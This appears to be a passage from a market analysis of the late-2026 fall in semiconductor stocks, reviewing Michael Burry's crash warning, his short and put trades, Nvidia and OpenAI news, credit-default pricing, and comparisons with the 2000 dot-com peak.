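The SOX fell 6.4% on 4 December, the day after it closed above 10,000 for the first time in three weeks. Ehsan mentions a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI ended November with annualized revenue of about $50 billion, roughly the same as two months earlier and almost 20% below its internal target. Ehsan also mentions Nvidia's announcement that it would miss its 4 December deadline for filing its quarterly report with regulators and expected to file by 9 December.

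The OpenAI news fits the day's trading better than the late report does. A late report can be a sign of accounting trouble, so it would be a natural reason to sell Nvidia. But Nvidia had a much larger weight in the SMH fund than in the SOXX fund, so SMH should have fallen further if investors were mainly worried about the filing. SMH fell 6.05%, and SOXX fell 6.59%. AMD and Broadcom, which both agreed in 2025 to supply OpenAI with chips, lost about 8% each.

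It is also the first of these events that bears directly on Burry's argument about orders. OpenAI's revenue fell short of its target by about $12 billion a year, little more than a week of Nvidia's expected sales. The greater danger was OpenAI's spending commitments, which made up more than a third of Microsoft's contracted future revenue. A company with flat revenue can't meet such commitments without new investors. But two slow months might also mean that OpenAI's customers had moved to a competitor, which would need chips too.

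### Revenue kept growing

EconoTimes reported that Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to 25 October was $115.8 billion, up 103% from a year earlier, and that the company forecast about $130 billion for the next quarter. Marvell, which makes networking chips for data centers, reported a 52% increase in revenue. In November, Nvidia's shares fell 25% and Marvell's fell 26%.

Chip stocks had fallen because shareholders were paying less for each dollar of profit, and the bullwhip effect that Burry described in May had not occurred. In late May the SOX traded at about 25.6 times expected profits. With unchanged profit forecasts, the fall to 9,362 would have brought that multiple below 19. Forecasts mostly rose in the following months, so the actual multiple was probably even lower.

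Shareholders may still have been right to sell, because share prices usually turn before profits do and chip revenue depended heavily on high prices. Thoelcke reports that worldwide chip sales were up 79% in the first quarter, with average selling prices up 57%. Those figures imply that the number of chips sold rose only about 14%, since 1.57 × 1.14 is 1.79.

Nvidia's margins had begun to fall, as Burry had predicted. Its managers expected the gross margin to drop from 74.9% in the quarter to April to between 71% and 72% in the quarter after October, according to Tiarsmith. A drop of three to four points in three quarters is consistent with Burry's forecast of 15 points over four years, but Nvidia's managers expected the decline to end there.

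### What Burry did next

In early June Burry compared the two months to 2 June with the two months before the dot-com peak. The SOX reached its record on 22 June, so his timing for chip stocks was very good, at least by the standard of earlier crash warnings. One of the chart overlays, which matched the starts of the falls of 1995 and 2021, had implied a peak on 26 June, four days late. This is weak evidence that the overlay could predict the peak, because four equally reasonable overlays gave dates spread over six months, and one of them was likely to fall near any peak in that period.

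His timing for the wider market was worse. The June comparison also covered the Nasdaq-100, which kept reaching new highs until October. In November Burry compared the 6 October high with March 2000. If the comparison can move to a new date whenever prices rise, it will eventually match the real peak.

#### Micron

On 1 July Burry sold Micron shares short at $1,051.87, after they had risen 241% since the start of the year. 科创板日报's *AI狂欢”末日将至* (2026) reported that he chose a direct short because Micron puts looked overpriced, and that he warned AI chip stocks faced a 30% correction. When Samsung and SK Hynix announced a huge chip complex in South Korea, he called it "the beginning of the end", the Miami Herald reported. This was a better argument than the shape of a chart, because new supply has ended earlier memory booms.

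Micron closed at $656.39 on 5 November, 38% below the price at which Burry had shorted it. Doug Kass had shorted the stock seven weeks before Burry, at $790.14 on 11 May, and by 1 July he was down 33%. Many investors would have abandoned the trade after a loss that size, but if Kass still held his position on 5 November, he was up 17%.

#### In and out of the puts

In October Burry moved most of his bets against individual companies into puts on the Nasdaq-100 and chip funds, according to The Korea Daily. He then traded them quickly. 东方财富网's *大空头”Michael Burry表示：卖掉了一半持有的英伟达看跌期权* (2026) reports his sales of 20 November, and 金融界's *大空头”Burry最新持仓* (2026) reports the next batch. The second article appeared late on 23 November, New York time, and relied on an account that tracks his posts.

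| Date | Trade | SOX that day |
|---|---|---|
| 5 November | Sold a quarter of his chip-fund puts | −12.3% |
| 12 November | Doubled his Nasdaq-100 puts and bought back SMH puts | not available |
| 20 November | Sold half of his Nvidia puts and half of his SMH puts | −10.7% |
| By 23 November | Sold his remaining SMH puts, 75% of his Nvidia puts and half of his April 2027 Nasdaq-100 puts | +14.0% |
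| 25 November | Sold his remaining Nasdaq-100 puts | not available |

Burry sold puts during the falls on 5 and 20 November and bought them back during the rebound in between. SMH dropped from $486.75 on 13 November to about $400 on 20 November, so the puts he had bought back must have gained a lot before he sold half of them. His own posts are the only evidence for these trades, as Tiarsmith points out about the ones on 12 November.

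By 25 November Burry was "temporarily almost entirely long", meaning he owned shares and had few bets on falling prices. He still held puts on Palantir, and about a quarter of his portfolio was in cash. When Nvidia plunged on 20 November, he bet that it would rise, and he said that bet had already doubled in value. He planned to short the stock again if it approached $200, but it ended the month at $152.55.

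This doesn't mean Burry thought chip stocks were cheap. His largest holdings included the online retailers MercadoLibre and JD.com, and he said he was still looking for chances to bet on a fall. But readers who had sold in May and were waiting for him to call the bottom could not tell whether he had.

#### The credit warning

Four days later Burry urged his followers to read an essay in which a former bank analyst, writing as Groundbreaker, argued that lenders were charging AI companies too little. *Michael Burry Is Almost All Long* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that in mid-November, insuring Oracle's debt against default for five years cost 3.16% a year, up from 0.76% a year earlier, while insuring CoreWeave's cost 11.45%.

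The essay turns those prices into chances of default. If lenders lose 60% of their money in a default, a common assumption, the yearly risk that would justify Oracle's price is 3.16% ÷ 0.6, or 5.3%. Over five years that gives:

chance of default = 1 − *e*^(−5 × 0.053) = 23%

The same calculation gives 61% for CoreWeave. These figures overstate the real risk of default, because sellers of default insurance charge extra for taking on risk. Still, the price of insuring Oracle's debt had quadrupled in a year. When borrowing becomes that expensive, companies build fewer data centers and order fewer chips. In the essay's words, "a credit problem becomes a capex problem". This explains how orders could fall more specifically than anything in Burry's May posts. It applies best to companies that have to borrow, and the four largest chip buyers could still fund most of their spending with their own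 cash.

### What became of the SOXX puts

Thoelcke reports that the share split that changed the strike price of Burry's puts from $330 to $110 took effect on 5 November, the year's worst day for chip stocks. The fund's quoted price fell from about $450 to $131.90, an apparent loss of 71%, but the loss adjusted for the split was 12%.

The fund never closed below the strike. The estimates below update the earlier example, in which a buyer paid $10 per old share on 8 May. They use the same formula, but with volatility of 60% to 75% for the two later dates, because chip stocks had begun to swing widely.

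| Date | SOXX, new shares | Fall needed to reach $110 | Estimated value per old share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 May | $173 | 37% | $10 |
| 20 November | $123 | 11% | $16–23 |
| 4 December | $138 | 20% | $5–9 |

A buyer who sold the puts on 20 November would have made a good profit, even though they would have paid nothing if they had expired that day. Waiting two more weeks would probably have meant a loss. By then, the puts would be worth something at expiry in mid-January only if there was another 20% fall in six weeks.

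SOXX's highest value of the year was $218.41 in new shares, according to iShares, 26% above its 8 May close. By 4 December it had fallen 37% from that high but was still well above the strike. That was close to the case in which an investor predicts a crash correctly and still loses the premium.

Burry no longer held these puts by 25 November. By then he described himself as almost entirely long, apart from puts on Palantir and one other company. It isn't clear when he sold the earlier puts or for how much, so outsiders can't tell whether the bet he disclosed in the spring made money.

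### Scoring the warning

Suppose two readers each had $10,000 in the SOX at the close on 8 May. One kept it there, while the other sold and earned 3.6% a year on cash.

| Date | Stayed in the SOX | Moved to cash | Who was ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 June | $12,430 | $10,040 | Holder, by $2,390 |
| 30 September | $10,730 | $10,140 | Holder, by $590 |
| 20 November | $7,140 | $10,190 | Seller, by $3,050 |
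| 4 December | $7,950 | $10,210 | Seller, by $2,260 |

The table leaves out taxes and chip stocks' tiny dividends. On 4 December the seller could have bought 28% more of the index than the holder owned. After paying 15% tax on the gain, the investor in the earlier example who bought SOXX at $200 could still have bought back 14% more shares than before. Burry's advice to sell came after the market had closed on 8 May. A reader who sold at Monday's close would have done about 2% better, because the SOX rose that day.

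To benefit from the warning, a seller also had to stay out of chip stocks for months, including the first six weeks, when they rose 24%. Many people who sell on a warning buy back in when it seems to have failed, and anyone who did so near the June record lost about a third of their money by December.

The S&P 500 was little changed seven months after the warning. $10,000 in the index on 8 May was worth about $10,480 on 10 August and $9,860 on 4 December, plus roughly $60 of dividends. Holding cash would have left an investor around 3% better off, a gap that a few good days in the market could close. Burry hadn't told readers to sell the whole market, though some headlines about a crash gave that impression, so the index's performance doesn't count against him. The banks' forecasts look worse. Morgan Stanley, Goldman Sachs and Deutsche Bank had all expected the index to end the year at 8,000,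 which on 4 December would have required a gain of nearly 10% in less than four weeks.

How well Burry did also depends on what counts as being right:

- **A crash.** On 20 November the SOX was 43% below its record, which passes the 40% mark that Greenwood and colleagues used. At the end of the month it was 36% below, so a study that used month-end prices wouldn't count it yet.
- **"Much lower prices."** A fall to 30% below the 8 May close would take the SOX to about 8,240. It came within 2% of that level on 20 November. From its 4 December close it would need to drop another 12% by May 2027.
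- **A "complete reversal".** By 4 December the SOX had lost about 70% of what it gained between its March low and its June record. It was still 32% up for the year. The Nasdaq-100, the index Burry named, was nowhere near a complete reversal.

### The same point after the 2000 peak

By 4 December 2026, 165 days had passed since the SOX's record. The Nasdaq Composite peaked on 10 March 2000, and 165 days later, on 22 August, it was about 22% below its high. It had dropped 37% by late May and then gained 35% by the middle of July, so a reasonable investor could have believed that the worst was over. Chip stocks had followed a similar course, with wider swings, and were much nearer to their record than the SOX was in December 2026.

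Measured from their peaks, chip stocks had fallen further in 2026 than at the same stage in 2000, but the wider market had fallen less. The Nasdaq-100 was down about 13% on 4 December, 59 days after its October high, while the Nasdaq Composite had lost about 27% in the first 59 days after its 2000 peak.

Most of the losses came after the summer rebound of 2000. By 20 December the Nasdaq Composite was 54% below its high, and the SOX went on to lose 84% by October 2002. The rebound did not help investors predict those losses, and the rebounds of 2026 are no better as a guide. The SOX gained 13% between 5 and 13 November and 19% between 20 November and 3 December, but fell sharply soon after each gain.

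Before 2026, the SOX had fallen by more than 10% in consecutive months in 2000, 2002, 2004 and 2008, according to Ehsan. The 2000 falls came early in a slump that lasted two more years. The 2008 falls took the index from 352.82 to 198.24 and ended within weeks of its low.
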